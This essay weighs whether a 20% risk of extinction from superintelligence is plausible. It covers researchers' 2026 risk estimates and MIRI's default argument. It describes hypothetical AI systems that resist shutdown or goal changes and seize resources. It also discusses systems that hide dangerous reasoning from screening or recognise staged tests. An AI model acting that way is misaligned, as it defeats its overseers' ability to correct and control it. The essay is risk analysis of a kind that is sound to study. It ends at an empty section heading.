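# Is a 20% or Greater Risk of Extinction from Building Superintelligence Plausible?

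## What does a 20% extinction risk mean?

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than people will cause everyone's death. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it stayed under control. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts this history in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, but thinks the fear is much exaggerated.

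Many people who fear extinction from superintelligence now put a percentage on the risk, and 20% is a common figure. It means little unless they also say which outcome it covers, by what date, and on what assumptions. These can differ so much that people with exactly the same beliefs may give figures of 10% and 40%, and people who agree on 20% may disagree about nearly everything else.

### The terms

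Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. Extinction means the death of all humans, so the collapse of civilization or the death of most people would not count. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot win back, though people might survive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, so a takeover with billions of survivors would normally count.

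Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, intend. Klainerman objects that people disagree deeply about values, so there is no single set for a machine to match. This is a real problem for some purposes but a small one for preventing extinction, since nearly everyone agrees that an AI should not kill everyone.

"P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing existential catastrophe, but people use the term loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. A person's p(doom) may therefore include disasters that don't require superintelligence.

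All these figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something will happen. They can't be based on observed frequencies, as an insurer's estimate of fire risk can, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. A person who gives a 20% risk considers extinction about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of five. Such an estimate can still be better or worse supported, and it has to be consistent with the person's other probabilities.

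### One set of beliefs, several percentages

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, a 40% chance of AI takeover if anyone does, and a 50% chance of extinction if takeover happens. Suppose also that she sees no other way for AI to kill everyone.

Suppose somebody builds superintelligence in 500 of 1,000 possible futures. AI takes over in 200 of those 500, and everyone dies in 100 of those 200. In the other 100 takeovers, some people survive but no longer control their future.

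| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |
| If someone builds superintelligence, will everyone die? | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Will AI take over? | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| If someone builds superintelligence, will it take over? | 0.4 | 40% |

She could give 10%, 20% and 40% in three interviews without changing her mind. Her p(doom) is 20% if she counts every takeover as doom, but her probability of extinction is only half that, 10%.

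The 10% in the first row is the overall risk, and the 20% in the second is the conditional risk, the probability of extinction given that superintelligence exists. A treaty that halved the chance of anyone building superintelligence would cut her overall risk to 5% but leave the conditional risk at 20%. Her overall risk also depends on the time span. If she thinks the chance of superintelligence rises from 50% within a decade to 90% within a century, and nothing else changes, her overall risk rises from 10% to 18% while the conditional risk stays at 20%.

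People who disagree about whether 20% is too high or too low mostly disagree about the conditional risk, which is the chance of extinction if developers build superintelligence under current conditions. Those conditions include today's training methods, today's knowledge of alignment, and competition between companies and between states. They matter because someone could think superintelligence would be very dangerous if built now but fairly safe if built after fifty years of careful work.

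### September 2026

These distinctions mostly concerned specialists until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He also wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

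The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans. Speaking for himself and not the company, he added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. His colleague Samuel Marks, also writing in a personal capacity, described the danger more loosely as "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

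That same day, the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the estimate. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but he also said that nobody knows how to give a sensible figure. He confirmed to the presenter that he meant AI killing all humans.

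Klainerman reports that Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. President Trump called the fears a "hoax", and the investor Michael Burry suggested that AI companies were talking up the power of their products to lift their valuations before going public, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 and that the warnings were "not grounded in science", in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

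Coxon's warning seems unlikely to be marketing. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The suspicion of marketing is harder to dismiss for a company weeks away from a public listing, and Huang also has a financial interest because he sells the chips the industry runs on. Financial interests are a reason to check what any of them says, but they have no bearing on whether 10% is too high.

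### What the quoted figures measured

Press reports mixed these estimates with older ones and changed the meaning of some. Axios gives Hinton's range of 10–20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, gives it as the chance of societal collapse, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives it as the risk of "catastrophic harm". Every extinction is a catastrophic harm, but many catastrophic harms would leave most people alive, so the same range can hold for all three outcomes only if nearly every AI catastrophe ends in extinction. The best evidence of what Hinton means is his "yes" on *Newsnight* and a later *Guardian* interview in which he again spoke of extinction, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

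The table lists several of the figures circulating that autumn. Geoffrey Irving formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams works at OpenAI.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time span and condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | death of all humans | next decade | CBS News |
| Hinton, to the BBC | about 10% | death of all humans | a decade | NDTV |
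| Hinton, to *The Guardian* | 10–20% | extinction | coming decades | DoNews |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | no time span | Klainerman |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no time span | Axios |
| Huang | 0% | "the end of the world" | by 2030 | CBS News |

It would be a mistake to average this column of percentages. Amodei's 25% might contain a large risk of extinction or hardly any. Williams's 70% rests on the assumption that governments and companies do nothing, so he could consistently hold a much lower overall figure if he expected them to act. Even the sharpest clash in the table, between Huang and Hinton, is less of a contradiction than it looks, because no chance by 2030 is compatible with 10% by 2036. (Huang does reject the 10% as well, on other grounds.)

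Estimates of when the danger will arrive also change. Hinton said on *Newsnight* that he once thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The article also mistakenly attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

Hubinger's 10% is an overall risk with a ten-year limit, so his risk conditional on superintelligence being built could still be 20% or more. In a follow-up post, he said that current models pose a "low" risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Nearly all of his 10% must therefore come from scenarios in which superintelligence arrives within the decade. If he were certain that it would arrive by then, his conditional risk could be as low as just over 10%. If he gave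 its arrival an even chance, the conditional risk would be over 20%, and at one chance in four it would be over 40%. His post is compatible with all of these, so it doesn't show whether he puts the conditional risk above or below 20%.

Some of the most informative statements included no number. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Under that condition, he expects loss of control but describes mass death only as a possibility, and the death of most people would still not be extinction.

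### Two charges of wishful thinking

Each side accuses the other of believing what suits it. The first accusation comes from defenders of the default argument, which holds that superintelligence developed under current conditions leads to extinction unless something unusual prevents it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares defend it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes Yudkowsky's position as near-certainty. To someone who holds it, a conditional risk of 20% is surprisingly optimistic, because it implies an 80% chance that humanity survives if it builds superintelligence. Defenders of the default argument see little basis for the 80% when even the person who leads alignment research at a leading company says that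 there is no plan. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or an AI in control might have some reason to spare people, but they consider these only hopes until someone supplies evidence. The chance that governments will forbid superintelligence in time lowers the overall risk of extinction, but not the risk if superintelligence is built.

Critics make the opposite accusation, that believers present a fear as a finding. Klainerman objects to "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty". He also quotes Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, who says that putting "uncertain prophecies into an equation" does not make them scientific facts. Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Sankar is right about equations, and his point applies to the worked example above. Multiplying the 40% by the 50% keeps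 a person's beliefs consistent with one another but adds no evidence for either number.

Hinton concedes much of this. He told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", as Scribner notes. DoNews reports that he told the *Guardian* he was not making a prediction but conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and that he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. This is a sensible defence of speaking up, but if 10% only means "far too likely to ignore", Hinton's number cannot help anyone decide whether the risk is 10%, 20% or 90%.

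Calling a 20% risk plausible means only that a careful person who knows the evidence could reasonably assign probabilities to takeover, and to extinction after takeover, whose product is at least 0.2. A 40% risk of takeover with a 50% chance of extinction afterwards is enough, as is a 25% risk of takeover with an 80% chance of extinction afterwards. Defenders of the default argument claim far more. For a conditional risk of 95%, both steps need probabilities of at least 95%, or about 97.5% each if they are equal. The defenders have to show that current methods produce AI systems with goals nobody intended, that such systems would win a contest for control and leave no survivors, and that all the ways things might go better are together very unlikely.

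Critics need different evidence depending on which risk they dispute. If superintelligence could cause extinction only by taking over, they can refute a 20% risk from building it by showing that the chance of a takeover, once it is built, is under 20%. They don't need to show that people would survive a takeover. Doubts about whether superintelligence is coming don't lower this conditional risk. Klainerman gives reasons to doubt that AI will soon sustain its own improvement without people. If he is right, the overall risk over the next decade is lower, perhaps much lower, but the risk if someone builds superintelligence is unchanged.

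The weak basis for a 20% estimate doesn't imply that the true risk is lower. A demand for a defensible quantitative model would apply to low estimates as much as to high ones. In a CNN interview described in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Hinton argued that Huang's confidence is also misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. Huang has offered no model to support a 0% estimate.

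## Why do some researchers expect extinction by default?

Yudkowsky and Soares also reach near-certainty by argument rather than calculation. They start from a few claims about how developers make AI systems and how any very capable system would behave, and they think these claims make survival very unlikely. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 with extensive online supplements. In February of that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Soares, had posted *The Problem*, a free introduction to the same danger, on its website. In it, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This is the overall risk if governments do little. If the research leaders are considering only extinction caused by superintelligence, the risk given that superintelligence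 is built cannot be lower than the overall risk, so they must put that above 90% as well.

The default argument rests on five claims:

- Training selects for behaviour and does not let developers specify the goals behind it, so an AI system will probably end up with goals nobody intended.
- Systems able to do long and difficult tasks pursue goals persistently.
- Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources.
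- Intelligence does not bring human values with it.
- Alignment has to work in the first system that could defeat humanity, because a failure there leaves nobody in a position to try again.

Extinction also requires such a system to win and to leave no survivors.

### Training selects behaviour

A language model is a neural network with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and calculate how to change each parameter slightly to improve the prediction. They make those changes and repeat the process with more text, a method called gradient descent. In later stages, they use similar methods to reward whole answers or completed tasks. Nobody writes a goal into the network at any stage, and nobody can reliably identify a goal by inspecting the finished parameters. MIRI says that developers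 "grow" AI systems rather than design them.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's supplements. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer red barns, but it might as easily come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and most likely it would have some mixture of these preferences. All of them would lead the AI to paint the barn red in training, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter system that could get bright colours or approving looks in some other way.

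In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett argue that many different goals are consistent with the same behaviour, so an AI trained on the basis of its behaviour will by default pursue goals its developers did not intend.

This makes the danger different from the one in stories about genies. MIRI uses a distinction from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues between outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe to give an AI, and inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the AI at all. A genie that grants a badly worded wish is a failure of outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem because it thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI a goal they have chosen.

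The barn example shows that an AI's goals might differ from the intended ones even when its behaviour is perfect. The argument that they will differ also assumes that the intended goal has no great advantage over all the other goals that fit the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares support this assumption mainly with a comparison to human evolution.

### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food and a desire for sex, rather than a desire to copy their genes. Sweet and fatty food used to be a good guide to nutrition, and sex used to lead reliably to children. Once people could make junk food and contraceptives, they could satisfy these desires without getting the nutrition or having the children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will similarly give AI drives that go along with good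 behaviour under training conditions, but no longer do so when the system is smart enough to have new options.

Critics have found many differences between natural selection and AI training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training for a particular task to breeding animals, where a breeder can look at each generation and keep the animals with the temperament he wants. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose book review Harms was answering, similarly objects that natural selection could not prepare humans for contraception, but developers can think ahead and train an AI in unfamiliar situations so that its good behaviour carries over.

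Harms agrees that this difference is important and gives some hope. But he doubts that AI companies are doing enough of this training, or that anyone could train for technologies that do not exist yet. His example is a human mind that is copied onto a computer and then edits itself until all it wants is to do accounting. It is hard to say what a superintelligence should do about such a being, and almost nothing in a language model's training is relevant to the question.

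Another difference seems to favour the optimists. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them desire it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing about kindness, harm and what people want from each other before developers start rewarding it for good behaviour, so it already has the concepts they would like it to act on.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that understanding a motive is different from having it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book, they write that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and can learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. They also think gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce real friendliness. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to produce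 a whole brain. Genes that build a genuine friend are a simpler way to produce someone who looks like a friend than genes that encode a complete guide to when lying is useful. Gradient descent has much less need of the simple solution, because it adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly and can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that sympathy began as a shortcut that language models had no reason to develop. Early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe.

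This argument could also be reversed. If gradient descent can store far more detail than a genome, it might also copy human decency in far more detail than evolution managed. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The analogy shows only that a process which selects strongly for one thing can produce a mind that aims at another. A forum answer under *Natural selection vs gradient descent* notes that this point can be made without evolution, because a model trained to earn a reward need not have the reward as its goal or even know what the reward is. We cannot infer from a single historical case how often training will miss its target or by how much, so the analogy does not support a figure of 95%.

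### Could training on approval be enough?

Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI avoids catastrophic misalignment by default at about 70%. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones people preferred. He argues that training a model on human writing and then rewarding it for behavior people approve of naturally produces a model people approve of, and that punishing attempts to harm people more heavily than any other fault should make such attempts very rare.

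Harms has several replies. Raters reward what they like to hear, which isn't always true or good for them. If slaveholders had done the rating, he writes, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. Training can also only punish what happens during training, and he doubts that developers have given models much, if any, direct training against killing people or seizing power. If they did stage a takeover as a test, a smart enough system might recognise it as a test. He also thinks that training could generalise in the wrong direction. In most tasks a system that loses its computing time or other resources is more likely to fail, so it might learn to value safety and power everywhere. (He later added that part of his reply may miss its target, since Bentham's Bulldog was probably using "RLHF" loosely for today's alignment methods in general.)

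The slaveholder example is a good objection to using RLHF to find out what is right, but it is a weaker argument for expecting extinction. The AI in the example would defend slavery, but there's no reason to expect it to kill the slaveholders. Harms also asks whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has the correct position on population ethics, the branch of ethics about how many people should exist and how well off they should be. Perhaps it doesn't, but most people have no worked-out position on population ethics, and that doesn't lead them to exterminate anyone.

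Defenders of the default argument would answer that errors in an AI's values become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. According to MIRI, many goals that are safe in a weak system become dangerous when a sufficiently capable one maximizes them. A superintelligence with some of our values could sacrifice the rest to pursue the ones it has. The risk therefore depends heavily on how close an AI's values must be to human values for people to be safe. Even pessimists disagree about this. *Foom & Doom 2*, which argues that alignment is technically hard, lists "the narrowness of the target" and the evolution analogy as two of three reasons for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

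Harms believes that no existing AI is aligned, and that current models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much damage. He thinks tests of these models do reveal misbehaviour, but says he would not believe they were aligned even if everything seemed fine. He is partly right, because a model that was good enough at deception would also pass the tests. But if misbehaviour in tests is evidence of misalignment, its absence must be at least weak evidence against misalignment.

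### Does an AI need wants?

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers's main argument at the time was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us all, and he questioned whether AI has any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls his arguments from that period "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and have well-known replies. He has since joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, though he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view.

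Proponents usually reply that the argument does not require a system to want things in the human sense. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific outcome. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which presumably feels nothing about winning but never goes easy on an opponent and finds another plan whenever one is blocked.

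The rejoinder leaves out that an AI could be extremely persistent within a task and have no goal beyond it. Stockfish will look for a way around any defence on the board, but it does nothing to stop you from closing the program, because its goal is limited to the game.

MIRI answers that the tasks companies most want AI to do have no such boundary. Anyone who runs a large engineering project for a year has to anticipate late deliveries, changed laws and people who get in the way, and has to keep going regardless. MIRI argues that chatbots seemed to lack goals for the same reason they were bad at long projects. It adds that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more long-term planning than its predecessors, also acted more tenaciously. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent systems that only answer questions will come well before superintelligent agents, so that people can use the question-answering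 systems to help solve alignment. Harms replies that the world isn't on track for that, since chatbots are becoming more like agents by the day.

This claim seems the hardest of the five to deny, at least as a prediction about what companies will build. It doesn't specify what the goals will be or how much of the world they will concern.

### Power as a means to almost anything

People still discuss two parts of the argument in the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them. One, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals (Bostrom 2012). An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and intermediate goals as means to them. A consequence, according to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), is that a superintelligence would by default have an incentive to acquire the resources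 that people are now using, because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources.

MIRI illustrates the reasoning with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in its way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. The ball stays at the bottom if people switch the AI off or change its goal, so the AI has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would not want people to build a second one, which might compete with it for the universe's resources or destroy it.

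Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, objects that arguments of this kind often show that some force is greater than zero and then treat it as if it were unlimited. Nearly every shopkeeper would benefit from more money, but few rob banks. An agent has to weigh the benefits of power against the effort and risk of gaining it and against whatever else it cares about, and how much power is useful depends on its goal. An AI that has to finish a tax return by Friday might gain a little from a second computer, but nothing from controlling a continent. Similarly, training may well push a system to pursue goals, but it doesn't follow that the system will pursue them relentlessly.

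Defenders of the default argument can reply that the shopkeeper is a poor comparison, because shopkeepers have consciences and the police can catch them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would lack a conscience, and if it were capable enough it would have little to fear from anyone, so even a slight advantage from taking control might be enough reason to do it. This reply is fair for goals without limits, such as making as much of something as possible, but weaker for goals that the system can achieve completely with few resources.

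Developers might therefore try to build only systems with limited goals. AI Impacts, in its restatement of the case for extinction risk, accepts that some ways of defining goals produce very constrained behaviour, but considers such systems unlikely to be valuable and therefore unlikely to exist. That conclusion seems hasty, because much valuable work consists of tasks with a clear end. Harms, who works on making AI systems corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown, hopes that unambitious systems are possible. But he says that no current method ensures a lack of ambition, and he expects companies to push for the most effective agents possible.

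Grace's objection does not refute instrumental convergence, since power is plainly useful for almost any goal. It shifts the question to how useful power is for the goals that training actually produces, and nobody has a good measurement of that.

### Intelligence without human values

The other thesis in Bostrom's paper, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. It is a reply to many people's first reaction, which is that a truly intelligent machine would not do anything so stupid as kill everyone for a pointless goal.

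Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Orthogonality*, also a supplement to the book, with the example of tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell huge numbers of them to feed a family could devote great intelligence to making them, and would not give up just because cubes are boring. Another mind could have exactly the same skills, but with the skills driving its actions directly, so that it makes cubes for their own sake. Such a mind could get full marks in an ethics exam. It would know which action was the most moral, but would still take the one that led to the most cubes.

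Moral realists, who believe that some things are objectively worth pursuing, may not accept this. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a being millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would find out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly if it were really rational. After weighing the objections, the essay gives the orthogonality thesis around a 50% chance of being true.

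This seems too low. The objection holds only if objective moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent system would both know them and be moved by them. Many intelligent people knowingly do wrong. The moral truths would also have to favour keeping humans alive, but a superintelligence devoted to producing pleasure might find more efficient ways to do so than keeping eight billion people alive.

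Still, the orthogonality thesis gives the default argument only limited support, because it is only about which goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a well-known defence of the thesis for arguing only against the very strong claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. One can reject that claim and still think that human designers would usually produce something friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limitation, writing that the thesis implies nothing about how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one goal or another. For that they rely on their claim that the goals gradient descent instils most easily are complex, weird and unintended. The orthogonality thesis therefore gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks ordinary training will probably produce decent AI systems.

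### The first critical try

AI developers normally make progress by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. MIRI argues that this stops working once a system is powerful enough to defeat humanity. Weaker systems are safe because they could not do that even if their goals were terrible, but many of the problems that matter in the more powerful system would not have shown up in the weaker ones. People therefore have to solve those problems on what MIRI calls "the first critical try".

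*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a similar version of the argument, though it finds the argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. In this version, developers train AI agents to follow instructions on tasks that are easy to grade and in situations where a mistake can't cause a disaster. The agents then become far more intelligent and gain far more freedom to act, and nobody can predict what they will do with that freedom.

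One objection is that progress might be gradual enough for people to learn about each system from the one before. A comment under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that a situation where mistakes kill you is different from one where they don't, but says the two could still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another comment, under *The Problem*, asks whether MIRI would reach the same conclusion if people had three years to work with AI systems close to human level before anything was obviously superintelligent. The commenter thinks this would make it much more complicated to say whether a takeover is likely, and that MIRI's outlook relies on very fast progress. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* similarly argues that the book still reads as if it assumes a fairly sudden jump.

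Harms denies that the core argument depends on the speed of progress. He is partly right, because even if AI improves slowly over twenty years, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and a failure with that system is final. But slow progress should make such a failure much less likely, because developers would have many more attempts with systems that are nearly as capable, and better tools by the time they build the critical one.

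MIRI has reasons to expect AI to surpass humans quickly. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing any human player in three days, without seeing a human game. Recursive self-improvement could make progress even faster. Some people also see a precedent in the sudden rise of humans, whose power over the world grew enormously while their brains changed little. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that this jump had a cause specific to evolution. Each human learned an enormous amount, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Progress appeared to leap once people could pass substantial knowledge to the next generation. AI developers already put their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns, so AI may have no similar leap ahead.

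What people learn from weaker systems also depends on whether those systems' faults are visible. MIRI warns that if developers reject every candidate whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may select for systems whose dangerous reasoning doesn't show. Harms adds that early thoughts of taking over may look harmless. For example, an AI might reason that it could help far more people if it had more reach, and sincerely believe it is following its principles.

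A more hopeful idea is to let AI systems do the alignment research. Bentham's Bulldog expects that for years AI will be good enough to help but not yet dangerous, and he thinks people could check its work. Gillen and Barnett don't expect AI-assisted research to be both safe and much faster than current research. Harms compares checking an alignment plan to checking banking software from a contractor you don't trust, where verifying 90% of the code doesn't make your money 90% safe. The comparison seems right for a finished plan that everyone's life depends on, but much useful research is not like that. If an AI looks for flaws in other people's plans, for example, humans can often check each flaw it finds.

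Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement *Instrumental Convergence* that a young AI might be under pressure to act before it is ready, because people could build a rival at any time. This helps the optimists, because people might catch an AI that moves too early and then shut down AI development, or at least stop believing that it was safe. Bentham's Bulldog expects attempts like this before any system is capable of winning. The pressure does not guarantee an early attempt, but it makes it harder to be almost certain that the critical system will come without a serious warning.

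### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is quite ordinary to be confident about an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Their usual comparison is chess. You can't predict Stockfish's moves, because if you could, you would be as good as it is, but you can predict that you will lose. The second part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a detailed story of how an AI destroys humanity. Astral Codex Ten's review notes their warning that the story is only an example and that nobody can know how things would really go. According to Harms, they consider the claim in the title "an easy call" but do not say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon.

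The chess comparison explains why these researchers are confident about who would win a contest. It doesn't show that there would be a contest, because Stockfish's programmers built it to be an opponent. Whether a superintelligence would be an opponent depends on its goals and on whether people corrected them in time. These researchers can be confident of extinction only if nearly all the possible paths end badly, which their critics dispute.

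Some researchers expect extinction by default because they think humanity survives only if something specific goes right. In their view, an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which involve keeping people alive, and no known method reliably selects those few. A 20% risk looks absurdly low to them because it implies an 80% chance that developers will get one of those few goals without a reliable way to select it. The calculation changes completely if training does steer AIs toward those goals, even crudely. The number of possible goals is then irrelevant, just as the huge number of possible arrangements of letters is little help in predicting whether the next email you receive will be readable.

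Harms also writes that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent many years and a huge amount of effort looking for solutions and found none. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but it is less clearly evidence about what ordinary training will do if nobody solves it. The book is a short introduction for the public, and Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors is probably making a mistake. A reader could therefore accept most of the argument and still put the risk of extinction well below 90%.

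### How certain does each claim have to be?

Suppose extinction requires four things once someone builds superintelligence under current conditions: the AI has goals its developers did not intend, those goals give it enough reason to take power from people, nobody corrects it in time, and it succeeds and leaves no survivors. If each step is equally likely given that the earlier ones have happened, a 95% chance of extinction requires a probability of nearly 99% at every step, while a 20% chance requires about 67%.

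For "default" to mean close to 100%, then, ordinary training must be nearly certain to fail to produce an AI safe enough to live with. Nearly all the goals that training might produce must give the AI an overwhelming incentive to take power, and years of work with weaker systems must almost never lead to a correction in time. The orthogonality thesis must also be nearly certain, because any real chance that intelligence brings good values with it directly lowers the total risk. The orthogonality thesis and the claim about persistent goals may be that certain. The arguments so far don't make the other claims nearly certain, and Harms himself concedes the most on those.

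The risk could still be 20% if the argument's claims were much weaker. The argument doesn't need the evolution analogy, since the barn example makes the same point. Someone who gave the orthogonality thesis only a 50% chance could still reach 20% if they gave everything else together a 40% chance. "Almost any goal" can become "most of the unintended goals that training is likely to produce", and the critical try can be a test that humanity often passes. Bentham's Bulldog gives alignment by default a 70% chance, which would leave a 30% chance of catastrophically wrong goals. Even then, the risk could reach 20%, but the three remaining steps would have to average about 87%.

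If ordinary training has more than an 80% chance of producing safe systems, this argument can't support a 20% risk of extinction, even if its other claims are certain. The main exception is a world with many superintelligences, where Harms points out that a single rogue system might kill everyone even if the vast majority were aligned.

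## What does the behaviour of AI systems so far show?

Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody can check directly whether ordinary training would make it acceptably safe. People can only observe how weaker systems behave. Both sides can cite plenty of evidence from the summer of 2026, but how far it should move an estimate of the risk depends on some simple arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

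### How an observation moves a probability

How much an observation should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the observation was if the default argument is right than if it is wrong. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives the default argument a 20% chance of being right and, for simplicity, thinks superintelligence would kill everyone if it is right and nobody if it is wrong. Of 1,000 possible worlds, the argument is right in 200 and wrong in 800. Then an AI incident happens, of a kind she expected in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. That leaves 120 worlds in the first group and 240 in the second. The argument is right in 120 of the remaining 360, so her estimate of the extinction risk rises from 20% to 33%.

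The quick way is to multiply the odds by the ratio, which turns 1 to 4 into 2 to 4. If an observation is only half as likely when the argument is right, the odds become 1 to 8, or 11%.

An incident can be alarming and still have a ratio of 1, if people on both sides had equal reason to expect it. Raising an estimate from 20% to 95% takes a combined ratio of 76, which would require more than six independent incidents with a ratio of 2 each. Lowering it from 20% to 1% takes a combined ratio of about 1/25. People can't simply multiply the ratios of incidents that share a cause, because after the first one the others are no longer much of a surprise.

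Hubinger and Hinton gave their figures in September 2026, after that summer's incidents. Someone who adopts their 10% and then raises it because of those incidents is counting the same evidence twice.

### The Hugging Face incident

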